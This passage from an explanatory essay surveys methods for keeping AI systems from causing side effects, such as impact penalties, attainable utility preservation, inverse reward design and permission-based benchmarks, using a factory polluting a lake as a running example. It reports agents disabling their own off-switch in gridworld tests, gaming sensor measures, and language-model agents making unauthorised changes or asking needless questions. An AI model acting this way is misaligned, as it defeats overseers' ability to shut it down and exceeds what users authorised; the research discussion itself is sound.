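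This approach works better for an AI that might seize a country than for one that might poison a lake. A dead lake might not change the air in Dhaka or share prices in Shanghai, so the designer would have to add variables about the lake. Armstrong and Levinstein's other suggestion, to cap the task reward but not the penalty, is more useful for the factory. In the simple factory model, λ was fixed, so a tenfold price rise made the task reward outweigh the penalty, and the lake died. If the total task reward can never exceed 10, a penalty of 11 outweighs it at any price.

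### Three measures based on lost options

Later researchers replaced the long list of variables with a measure of what the agent can still do.

**Relative reachability** comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N(x; y)]

where N is the number of steps from x to y, γ is a discount factor of at most one, and the maximum is over all policies. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states S, compared with the baseline:

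d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Suppose the state of the lake records only whether each of ten species is present, and the factory can remove a species but never restore one. If γ = 1, the measure depends only on whether a state can be reached. With all ten species present, the system can reach all 1,024 combinations. Losing one species puts half of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. A second loss raises the penalty to 0.75 and a third to 0.875. So the measure gives greater damage a larger penalty, unlike the omelette rule, but each further loss adds only half as much as the one before. The sixth adds less than 0.02. Krakovna and colleagues note that people value some states much more than others and suggest weighting the states accordingly, which would correct this if somebody could supply the weights.

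**Attainable utility preservation**, the method of *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the formulas are

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

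SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Dividing by SCALE makes the result independent of the units the designer used to express the goals. The agent is penalised for changing how well it could pursue the auxiliary goals, but it never has to pursue them.

**Future tasks**, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives a reason for counting lost options at all. Side effects matter, on this view, because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for its ability to carry out a task it does not yet know:

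r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · E[γ^N_i(s)]

F(i) is the probability of future task i, N_i(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from state s, and β is the weight. D(s) equals 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − γ before then. In the paper, every state is equally likely to be the goal of the future task.

A second version compares the agent with a reference agent that starts from the baseline state, and uses the longer of their two times to finish a future task. If catching a trout would take two steps had the factory stayed idle but now takes five, then with γ = 0.9 the extra reward falls from 0.81 to 0.59. If the factory's actions had made the trout quicker to catch, the reward would have stayed at 0.81. In a world without randomness, this version gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, so it adds an explanation more than a new behaviour.

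All of these fit one template, which the 2018 paper calls a value-difference measure:

d(s; s′) = Σ w_x · f(V_x(s′) − V_x(s))

Each x is a source of value, such as a state to reach or a goal to pursue, and w_x is its weight. The function f counts either only losses, as in relative reachability, or both gains and losses, as in attainable utility preservation.

### One decision at the factory

Suppose the factory's controller has two auxiliary goals, to keep the town's reservoir full and to keep the trout catch high. If it does nothing this week, it could later score 10 on the first goal and 8 on the second. If it bypasses the treatment pond, it could still score 10 on the first, but only 2 on the second. The bypass earns a reward of 1, and doing nothing earns 0.

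The penalty is |10 − 10| + |2 − 8| = 6 and the scale is 10 + 8 = 18, so the scaled penalty is 6/18, or one third. At λ = 0.5 the bypass is worth 1 − 0.17 = 0.83, so the system goes ahead. At λ = 4 it is worth 1 − 1.33 = −0.33, so the system stays idle. The choice changes at λ = 3.

Now suppose the waste would also wipe out a freshwater mussel that neither the reservoir nor the trout depend on. Losing the mussel doesn't change the value of either goal, so it adds nothing to the penalty. An action that only killed the mussel would have a penalty of 0/18, and no λ would prevent it. If the designer adds a third goal that is worth 10 with the mussel and 0 without it, the penalty for the bypass rises to 16/28, or 0.57, and the system does not choose the bypass at any λ above 1.75.

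Adding goals can also weaken the protection. Suppose the designer adds eight goals about the factory's machinery to the original two, each worth 10 whatever happens to the lake. The scale grows to 98, and the penalty for the bypass shrinks to 6/98, about 0.06. At λ = 4, the system used to stay idle, but now it bypasses the pond.

### The experiments of 2018 to 2020

Researchers first tried these penalties in small gridworlds. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learner for 10,000 episodes in each world and averaged the results over 20 runs. One world was the box puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which gave 50 points for reaching the goal and deducted one point for every move. The agent cannot restore the starting position after pushing the box in any direction, so a penalty for failing to return always reached its maximum. With that penalty, the agent took the shorter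 path and pushed the box into the corner. With a penalty based on relative reachability or attainable utility, it nearly always took the longer, safer path.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds, where the agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, undo a rescue it had just been rewarded for, or block a pallet on its way to someone. The agent had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned random numbers to states, and the penalty weight λ was 0.67. Attainable utility preservation avoided the bad outcome in all five worlds, relative reachability in three and an ordinary learner in two. Turner and colleagues attributed relative reachability's failures to its baseline and to its counting only losses, and expected it to pass all five tests if it used the same baseline as their method and counted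 gains too. The agent that passed all five had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

In one puzzle from the 2020 experiments on future tasks, an agent collects coins and can ruin boxes by pushing them into places from which it cannot retrieve them. With two boxes, an ordinary agent ruined both in every episode, as did an agent rewarded for reversibility. An agent given an exactly calculated future-task reward ruined none. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and an agent using a neural network approximation ruined an average of 1.04 of the three.

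The methods' memory requirements were one sign that they would not scale easily. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a harder test, SafeLife, and concluded in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on John Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Its reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns in its way. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells at the end differ from what they would have been without the agent.

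Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal. They had an agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress its observations into one number. They used that number as the goal without choosing what it should represent. Over a million further steps, they learned how well an agent could pursue this goal, then trained the final agent while gradually raising λ to 0.1. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

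| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward compared with the unpenalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The method reduced side effects, but unevenly. In a separate comparison of settings on the first task, the same version left just over half of the side effects, and results varied with the levels the program generated. Turner and colleagues also tested a plain penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. This penalty protected the green cells better than attainable utility did on the second and fourth tasks, but earned less reward. On the third task, the agent usually wandered and earned nothing.

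These results come from older agents that each learned a small artificial world from scratch and don't resemble the language-model agents companies now deploy. The results show that a penalty defined without reference to green cells can still protect many of them. But in every case, the program calculated the penalty from a state or image that included whatever the agent might damage.

### When the harmful change is the smaller one

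A penalty per kilogram of waste never leads Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant to use its harmless reaction. Suppose two reactions each yield 100 units of product, but one also produces 10 kilograms of poison and the other 50 kilograms of oxygen. With a penalty of λ per kilogram, the first is worth 100 − 10λ and the second 100 − 50λ. The poisonous reaction therefore scores higher at every positive λ, and the plant shuts down once λ reaches 10.

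Defenders of impact penalties can answer that mass is a poor measure of deviation. If the poison kills the trout, every auxiliary goal that involves trout loses value, while the oxygen barely affects those goals. Nobody has to know in advance which chemical is dangerous. Lindner and colleagues accept that values of this kind can separate good effects from bad. But someone must then choose values that are roughly right in every state the plant could reach, which is the kind of specification the penalty was meant to avoid.

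The answer still has some merit, because one goal about trout covers poison, heat and lack of oxygen, so the designer writes far fewer goals than there are causes of harm. But a goal about trout is close to the fish surveys that ecologists already use as indicators of a lake's state. The more carefully a designer picks auxiliary goals to protect a lake, the more the method resembles direct measurement, and the designer again has to choose what to include.

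### Repair also counts as change

Suppose the factory's controller could raise the attainable trout catch from 8 to 14 by restoring a reed bed. Attainable utility preservation gives this a penalty of 6/18, the same as for cutting the catch from 8 to 2. Lindner and colleagues make the same objection with the example of a plant that finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide. The plant should use it, but an impact penalty discourages it from doing so. Rewarding a system for measured improvements in the lake instead encourages it to make them.

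*Conservative Agency* penalises gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses, because an agent about to be shut down can improve its prospects on almost every goal by disabling the off-switch. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In the paper's off-switch test, the version that counted only losses disabled the switch. The 2018 paper reports the same result for its own loss-only measures when the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge, however, that penalising gains can impede desirable change more than penalising losses does.

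Which error is worse depends on the system. A controller that can only open and close valves, and cannot reach its off switch, has little scope to resist shutdown, so counting only losses seems the better choice for it. An agent with broad access to computers has more ways to resist, and the two-sided measure gives valuable protection against that.

Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose exempting the intended effect from the penalty. The designer can describe that effect far better than the unintended ones, so the penalty can leave out the tonnes of product, or the restored reeds, and apply to everything else. They warn that the penalty then does not protect against harm through the exempted channel. If the system's output is a message, for example, its content can be as dangerous as before.

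### How the description of the state matters

The ten-species calculation gave a penalty of 0.999 for killing everything in the lake. If the state records only whether the lake is alive or dead, the same event makes one of two states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. If the state does not include the lake, the penalty is zero. The lake and the factory's actions are the same in all three cases. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) identifies the lack of a measure that carries over from one setting to another as a major obstacle to studying side effects.

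Too much detail causes the opposite problem. Opening any valve changes the path of every drop of water in the lake, so a system that predicts these changes accurately and is penalised for them has a strong reason never to open one. If the designer lowers λ until the system does open valves, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real damage, because harmless turbulence and a fish kill both register as large deviations. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed keeping the variables coarse, so that the penalty depends on the seasonal average rather than on individual drops.

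Lindner and colleagues see two difficulties with measuring change only in coarse variables. Small actions can grow into effects that are visible even in those variables, as happens with the weather. And an advanced system may improve its predictions by changing how it represents the world, so that the designer no longer controls the level of detail. They think comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein had suggested, might work better in chaotic environments than comparing one actual course of events with one imagined course. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had turned the suggestion into a working method.

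### How large λ should be

The usual advice is to start with a λ so high that the system does nothing and lower it until the system does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this might not be safe. A designer could lower λ a million times while the system still does nothing, and the next step could skip the safe range entirely. There may also be no safe range.

The factory shows when this happens. The bypass earns 1 and has a penalty of 0.33. If running the waste through the pond earns 0.9 and has a penalty of 0.1, the pond is the best choice for any λ between about 0.43 and 9. If a cruder deviation measure gives the pond a penalty of 0.29, that range shrinks to between 2.3 and 3.1, and at a penalty of 0.3 it disappears. With the penalty at 0.29, a designer who starts at 8 and keeps halving λ would skip the range, because the system leaves the factory idle at 4 and bypasses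 the pond at 2.

No value of λ leads to the careful policy unless that policy causes less measured change per unit of reward than the careless one. The chemical plant fails this condition because its harmless reaction produces more waste for the same output. A narrow range of workable λ values therefore indicates a bad deviation measure, which more tuning cannot fix.

The experiments also had upper limits on λ. In the five gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, and with it any chance of pursuing the auxiliary goals. The penalty therefore equalled the scale it was divided by, and reaching the goal was worth 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. In SafeLife, a λ of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values made it stop moving.

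In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden performance function, which took account of the damage the agent did. That is a fair way to compare methods in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows what counts as damage, but a designer who had such a function for the lake would not need the penalty. The rule in the 2020 paper is more practical. It takes the highest weight at which the agent still completes its task, so the designer must decide how much output to give up but does not need a measure of harm. The rule finds the careful policy in the first pond example when 90% of the output is required, but it selects the poison in the chemical plant example.

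### Adjusting λ from observed losses

Recent work adjusts λ while the system runs. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the structure of attainable utility preservation but replace the auxiliary goals with overseers. An overseer can be anything that gives an action a score, such as a small language model. The penalty for an action adds up how far each overseer's score for it differs from the score for a cautious default action. After every step the program observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

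λ_next = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of loss the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a week with a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and a week with no loss lowers it by 0.005, so it takes nineteen weeks with no loss to offset one with a full loss.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over n steps is at most

α + ((λ_max − λ_start)/η + 1)/n

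where λ_max is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the default. The result holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary picks. If λ_max is 3 and the designer starts from 0, the limit after a year of weekly steps is 0.65, which promises very little. Starting from 3 brings it down to 0.07.

One test of the method used a text adventure game with a language model as the player. Five smaller models scored each action on things like harm and honesty. Separate calls to the player's own model counted ethical violations, and these counts supplied the loss. Without the penalty, the player committed avoidable violations in 21.5% of steps. With the penalty and a target of 10%, it did so in 10.9% of steps, and its reward fell only from 54 to 49.

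This answers the complaint that nobody knows how to set λ, but only for a designer who can observe the loss. In the game, a language model could count violations at every step. At the lake, the designer has no weekly figure for damage, and anyone who had one could use it as the stress term in the objective. The proof also assumes that the default action never causes a loss, but shutting down pumps mid-process may well cause one.

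The update rule has a further drawback for anything irreplaceable. λ keeps falling through a run of harmless weeks until something goes wrong and pushes it up again. A software company can tolerate an occasional failure of this kind, but a lake may not recover from even one. Limiting the rate of loss to 5% doesn't protect the trout if one of those losses is the last trout. Overman and Bayati accept that their method controls a long-run rate and suits extremely rare catastrophes less well.

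### Whether the content of the auxiliary goals matters

*Conservative Agency* made the surprising claim that the auxiliary goals can be random, and five random goals were enough in the crate puzzle. Turner and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between goals. A broken machine hampers almost every plan that uses the factory floor, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the right one. If that holds generally, the designer can protect what people value without first identifying it.

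Experiments in SafeLife gave the claim mixed support. Besides the compressed image, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried a goal made by randomly weighting the pixels of a blurred image. This goal cut side effects by 48% on the task with randomly appearing cells but made no difference on the task of removing red cells. If any goal is a sample of the same underlying thing, more goals should have helped, but agents with four or eight did worse than agents with one. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who said that understanding it would require better ways of interpreting what the agent had learned about each goal.

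Turner's later statements are more cautious about using the method than about the theory behind it. The SafeLife paper still says that the method works, to varying extents, for a wide range of uninformative goals, but it also warns developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the claim about random goals, but because it reprints the earlier work, this is only weak evidence of what he thought by then. In 2019, he and his co-authors had already speculated that an agent with a partial view of its world would do best with a few goals related to its task.

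The lake example suggests that the content of the random goals matters. In a gridworld, a random goal assigns a separate number to every possible state, so moving a crate into a corner automatically changes the goal's value. At the lake, the program can calculate goals only from what the sensors record. If it generates thirty random goals from the buoy's data, they will all be about oxygen at one spot, and none will reflect the death of the mussel.

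The correlation between goals also concerns what the agent itself can do. Breaking a machine limits an agent that needs it, but a factory controller can open and close its valves just as well after the lake beside it dies, even though the people who fished there have lost options. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli mention a related weakness, which is that effects far from the agent may not change its auxiliary values.

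In the text game, each of Overman and Bayati's five overseers had a subject, such as preventing harm or keeping trust, that somebody had chosen because people care about it. A designer could likewise appoint one overseer for drinking water and another for fish, but the mussel would be safe only if someone had thought to include it. Other researchers would instead learn the goals from the people whose lake it is.

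## Find out from people what must be protected

Whoever chooses the measure for the factory's objective, whether it is an oxygen reading, a health index or a set of auxiliary goals, has certain situations in mind. They may know that the factory discharges phosphorus but not that a supplier will offer a new solvent in three years. The measure is a fair guide to what they want in the situations they considered, but it may be no guide at all in others. A system that takes the measure as the definition of its goal will pursue it just as hard in those other situations.

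The alternative is to treat the index the designer wrote as evidence of what people want. The system follows the index in situations where the designer had reason to get it right and is cautious elsewhere, so nobody has to foresee the solvent. Every index rests on somebody's judgement of what matters, and this approach tracks which situations that judgement covers. The system can also use other evidence, such as the condition people have kept the lake in or their answers to its questions. Because it is trying to learn which changes people object to, it can in principle tell restoring a reed bed from destroying one, which a penalty on all change cannot.

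### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compare it to the way people understand speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. In the same way, a system can ask which true objectives would have led a sensible designer to write this particular reward. The calculation assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have tested:

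P(written reward | true objective) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here V is the value, under the true objective, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the tests, and β is the designer's reliability. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true objective given the written reward.

Suppose the designer tested the factory's controller in a simulation with two options. Sending the waste through the treatment pond yields 1,000 tonnes and no phosphorus, and bypassing the pond yields 1,001 tonnes and 10 kilograms of phosphorus. The designer could have rewarded tonnes alone, which leads to the bypass, but chose to also deduct a point for each kilogram of phosphorus, which leads to the pond. If they did not mind phosphorus, the bypass was worth one point more to them than the pond, so at β = 1 there was only a 27% chance that they would write the reward that leads to the pond. If each kilogram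 really takes a point off the outcome's value to them, the chance was above 99.9%. A system that started with even odds now puts the probability that the designer minds phosphorus at 79%.

The simulation contained no solvent. Suppose the system starts with even odds on two possibilities: that solvent is harmless, and that each kilogram released subtracts three points from the true reward. Neither written reward would have led the system to release solvent in the tests, so the designer's choice between them isn't evidence for either possibility, and the odds stay even. The written reward gives solvent a weight of zero, but the system can infer that nobody chose that weight deliberately.

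Now the supplier offers a process that yields 1,020 tonnes and releases 10 kilograms of solvent. It is worth 1,020 if the solvent is harmless and 990 if it is not. The average is 1,005, so a system maximising expected reward would switch from the pond, which is worth 1,000. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the agent score each plan by its lowest value under any objective the agent still considers possible. The solvent process then scores 990, so the factory keeps using the pond.

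They tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer's training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test maps were 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten could exist. An agent that took the reward literally often drove through the lava, but the cautious agent reliably avoided it when each type of terrain had its own label. In a harder version, the agent had no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each cell. The cautious agent still did better than the literal one, but by a much smaller margin when the designer had built the reward on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target.

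The method also offers some protection against gaming. In another test, two sensors always agreed during training but disagreed about the lava cells afterwards. The agent could not tell which sensor the designer had meant to rely on, so it went to a target that both sensors agreed on. Suppose the buoy's oxygen reading and the water's clarity had always improved together in the factory's simulation. An air pump beside the buoy raises only the oxygen reading, so a controller using this method would prefer a plan that improves both.

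### What the caution depends on

Judging plans by their worst case requires a reference point, and changing that point can reverse the decision. In the solvent example, suppose the program scores each plan by its difference from the solvent process. The solvent process then scores 0 whether or not the solvent is harmless. The pond scores −20 if the solvent is harmless and +10 if it is not, so its worst case is −20 and the factory switches to the solvent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the agent's average behaviour in training worked best. They attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps and expect the right choice to vary from case to case.

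The method also makes a system avoid good things that the designer did not anticipate. The system would steer away from an unexpected giant pot of gold just as it steers away from lava. If no test included a reed bed, the factory's controller might avoid planting one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the system will have to ask the designer about such cases.

Omissions cause more trouble for a lake. The method in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes as given the reward the designer wrote, the alternatives they could have written and the way the agent plans. Suppose the simulation included warm waste water and the designer could have penalised heat, but did not know that trout die in warm water. The system would treat the missing penalty as a sign that the designer doesn't mind heat. The model allows only for random mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic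 errors to later work. Ignorance of ecology causes systematic errors because designers will tend to miss the same slow or invisible harms every time, and a system that treats their omissions as deliberate will miss those harms too.

The solvent also has to look new to the system. Lava looked new because its 50 numbers differed from those of dirt and grass. If the factory has one buoy that measures oxygen, and the solvent does not affect oxygen, the water looks the same and the system has no reason to be cautious.

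### Evidence in the state of the world

People also leave evidence of what they care about without writing a reward. In the example that opens *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Alice has been walking around a room with a vase in the middle, and the vase is still intact when her robot arrives. Relatively few ways of moving around that room leave the vase unbroken, so Alice probably cared about it. The robot learns much less about her carpet, which would look the same whether or not she minded people walking on it.

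The paper's algorithm tries out possible rewards that Alice might have had. For each one it simulates the ways she might have acted over the last T steps, assuming that she usually picks better actions over worse ones. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the state the robot sees:

P(state now | reward) = Σ P(history | reward)

The robot takes the reward that makes the present state most probable as its estimate of what Alice wants, and adds that estimate to the reward for its task.

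The new algorithm did well in some cases where impact penalties struggle. In one gridworld, a toy train ran around a track, and an agent penalised for every departure from the starting state broke the train at once to keep it in place. The new algorithm left the train alone, as did an agent with a relative reachability penalty. In another gridworld, the train needed a fresh battery, which the reward did not cover. Both penalties counted using up a battery as a side effect, so the penalised agents let the train stop. The new algorithm inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wanted the train to run, so it put in the next battery, which is the kind of upkeep a reed bed needs.

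For the lake, suppose the old factory gave the town many chances to kill the trout. Each year, a careless town would have had a 10% chance of killing them off, and a careful town a 1% chance. If the trout are still there after 30 years, a system that starts with even odds should assign a 95% probability to the town having been careful, because a careless town had only about a 4% chance of keeping its trout that long.

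If the trout are gone, the same calculation puts the probability of a careful town at 21%. The system would conclude that people probably did not care about trout and that it need not protect what remains. But the town may have fought the old factory for 30 years and lost. The algorithm models one person who acts on her own wishes, while farms, factories and governments have unequal power over a lake, and its decline is evidence of what the most powerful of them did. The paper suggests modelling several people with different goals, but the system would still need to know who could have stopped the damage.

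A healthy lake can be just as uninformative. If the town never had the means to harm the trout, they would survive whether the town was careful or careless, so finding them leaves the odds even. The algorithm failed one of its tests for this reason. Alice's route never went near the vase, so an intact vase was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the algorithm was not given Alice's starting point, it considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and the robot left the vase intact. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* gives the example of oxygen, which people want to breathe. The atmosphere contains oxygen regardless of what people do, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it. The paper treats this as a minor problem for household robots but one that might matter for more capable systems. It matters for most substrates because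 people did not put them there, as with the oxygen in the air and the mussels in the lake.

The original algorithm needed hand-coded features and a complete model of how its world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with learned models that simulate actions backwards in time. The method reproduced a specific skill from a single state in a physics simulator for robots. However, that state came from a policy that was already the best one for the skill, whereas the state of a lake is hardly ever the result of anyone's best policy.

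### Asking which features may change

A system that cannot infer what people want can ask them. Asking about everything would be as tedious as listing every harm, so the system has to choose which questions to ask. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the world by its features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. Some features are free for the agent to change, some are locked, and the rest are unknown. The agent treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise.

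The agent first drops questions whose answers could not affect its plans. For each combination of answers, it finds the best plan those answers would allow, and it keeps only the questions about features that at least one of these plans would change. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a switch in a room with carpet, boxes and doors. Its best plan might dirty the carpet, but one of the boxes would never be in its way, so it doesn't ask about that box.

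The agent picks at most k of the remaining features to ask about in a single query. It chooses the set with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most it could lose by not having asked about a different set. Suppose a factory can produce 1,000 tonnes with its present process, 1,010 by warming the lake slightly, or 1,020 by releasing solvent, and can ask about only one feature. If it asks about temperature, the worst case is that warming is forbidden but solvent would have been allowed, and it loses 20 tonnes. If it asks about solvent, the worst case is that solvent is forbidden but warming would have been allowed, and it loses only 10, so it asks about solvent.

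Nobody in the town has heard of this solvent or seen it harm anything, so somebody says yes when the system asks whether it may release the solvent. The system then counts the solvent as free and releases it. Under inverse reward design, the same ignorance kept the factory from using the solvent. Here an uninformed answer removes that protection, because the method cannot record that the person did not know. The agent makes this worse by asking about the features whose release would gain it the most output, regardless of the harm that might follow. People also often depend on the system, or on the company that runs it, for the evidence behind their answers, and that evidence may be false.

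A simple repair would be to let people answer "I don't know" and to keep the feature locked when they do. That protects the lake until someone has studied the solvent. But a factory that discharges any water changes thousands of properties of the lake, so if every unknown property is locked, the factory may have no permitted plan. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a sequel by the same researchers, covers the case in which the agent starts without a safe plan. It describes how to choose the questions that will, on average, most quickly find one or prove that none exists. A working factory might have no safe plan, and then people have to decide how much harm they will accept.

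The queries also assume that the agent knows its own effects. Zhang and colleagues give the agent a complete model of its world, but a controller whose model leaves out mussels will never ask about them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) deals with agents whose models have such gaps, such as a robot that pushes a box over a rug when its model doesn't include the dirt this leaves. The agent can learn from the user's feedback, or the user can change the surroundings to prevent the harm. Both remedies require someone to notice the harm first, and mussels can disappear from the bottom of a lake years before anyone looks for them.

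Lindner and colleagues, in their review of impact penalties, suggest asking people for feedback when a large change is measured, instead of subtracting the change from the reward. This would suit the lake better than questions chosen by output alone, though it still covers only what somebody measures. A sudden change in the insects on the lake bed would prompt a question even if nobody had listed insects as a concern, and people could look into the cause before answering.

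### Permission in place of harm

Tests of software agents usually check whether the agent finished the user's task, and some safety tests look for harmful use of tools. SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, checks whether the user permitted each change, so it does not have to define harm. It uses this definition of what it calls collateral damage:

CD = W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

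W is the set of changes, or writes, that the agent made. A_explicit is the set of writes the task authorised, and A_implicit is a small set of permitted bookkeeping writes, such as marking an e-mail as read after answering it. Any write outside both A_explicit and A_implicit counts as collateral damage.

In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's complaint about a technical fault. The only change the agent is authorised to make is sending that reply. The system also holds an open support ticket about the same fault. Four of the eleven models met the user's goal by replying to the client, but then added an unauthorised comment to the ticket.

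The models made unauthorised writes in 15.2% of all runs. Some requests were ambiguous, such as one to forward "Alice's email" when Alice has sent two with the same subject. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of these runs they made a change without asking. The rate of unauthorised writes on the other tasks was 8.4%. This is a concern for methods that rely on questions, because a model may not recognise when it needs to ask one.

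More explicit instructions, tested with three models on a subset of 115 tasks, cut unauthorised writes by 52 to 71%, but the models met the goal less often, by 13 to 17 percentage points. The instructions were to stop and ask before any external change or any change to an item the user had not named. Across all the models, the share of runs with unauthorised writes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Asking too much is also an error, and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked needless questions in 17.3% of the clear tasks.

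The paper stresses that all these figures measure non-compliance, not harm. An extra comment on a ticket counts as a violation just as an e-mail to the wrong customer does, although the benchmark separately labels changes that outsiders can see. Counting only those changes lowers the overall rate from 15.2% to 7.6%. An authorised write never counts as damage, whatever it leads to. What counts as authorised is also open to dispute. Three people outside the project judged 106 writes and reached no clear majority on 28 of them. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark 72 times.

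### Training agents to stay within the rules

A list of rules can also serve as a training signal. Li and Shi (2026) observe in *RLVP* that software can often detect a bad move, such as phoning someone who has refused contact, more reliably than it can judge whether an agent is making progress. So they supplement the usual reward for finishing the task with a program that checks each action against fixed rules. The program deducts a penalty when an action breaks a rule and adds a credit when the agent does something a rule requires.

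The penalty adds information that the outcome lacks. During training, the agent makes several attempts at the same task and learns from the differences between their scores. If all the attempts fail, scoring by outcome alone gives them the same score, and the agent learns nothing. If one of the failed attempts also deleted a database, the penalty gives it a lower score than the others.

Li and Shi tested this on TerminalBench, where agents run real commands inside isolated copies of a computer system and the rules flag destructive ones. They trained a small model, with four billion parameters, using five random seeds. It committed 0.66 violations per episode with the penalty, compared with 3.71 when they rewarded only the outcome. It also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of about 4, so the penalty didn't make it passive. But it completed only 9.7% of tasks, compared with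 12.2% without the penalty. That difference is within the variation between seeds, and both rates are so low that we can't infer much about whether a capable agent would stay as useful under the penalty.

Other results show the method's limits. When Li and Shi used a penalty without any reward for the outcome, success fell to nearly zero with every seed, because an agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. On airline customer service, where the hard part is working out what the customer wants, even well-chosen rules never beat the outcome reward on average. They also replaced the rules with the model's own judgement of its behaviour in a simulated customer-service task. The judge caught every violation, but its false alarm rate of about 6% made it useless for training. The model committed 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 under the fixed rules, and never completed the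 task.

Li and Shi wrote their rules by hand and did not test the method on the live telephone calls they intend it for. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that make such calls. The reduction in violations is large enough to take seriously, but it is evidence only about known rules that a program can check.

### What a watershed lacks

Permission works in an office system because the software records every change. SABench records which item the agent altered, which fields and in what order, and it can replay those writes on a copy of the starting state to get the exact result. If a ticket has an extra comment, the log shows who added it. A watershed, the land that drains into the lake, has no such log. The phosphorus in the water may have come from the factory, a farm upstream or the mud on the lake bed, and nobody can rerun the summer without the factory to find out.

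Objects in an office system are also fairly separate, so changing one meeting usually doesn't affect the others. Even there, models made unauthorised changes in about 21 to 22% of runs when the relevant items were linked or spread over several tools, compared with 9.4% when the item stood largely by itself. The benchmark paper describes this as an association, not proof of a cause. In a lake, nearly everything is linked. Warm water affects algae, which affect oxygen, which affects fish, so permission to warm the water is in practice permission to change all of them.

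It's also unclear whose permission counts. A user can usually authorise changes to their own calendar, but the factory's owner cannot give permission on behalf of the people who drink the water, nor can those people give it for a town downstream. Someone may also approve one more kilogram of phosphorus every week for a year, and the lake will turn green even though each addition was properly approved.

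Permissions can still govern the factory's actions, even if they can't govern the effects on the lake. The controller's valve commands are as easy to log as e-mails, and a meter in the pipe can show whether the discharge stays below 40 kilograms of phosphorus a week. Because a program can check that limit, a penalty like RLVP's could train a controller to respect it. But whoever sets the limit has to decide whether the lake can take 40 kilograms a week, which they can't determine from a log of permitted actions.

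## Limit the system and trust no measure

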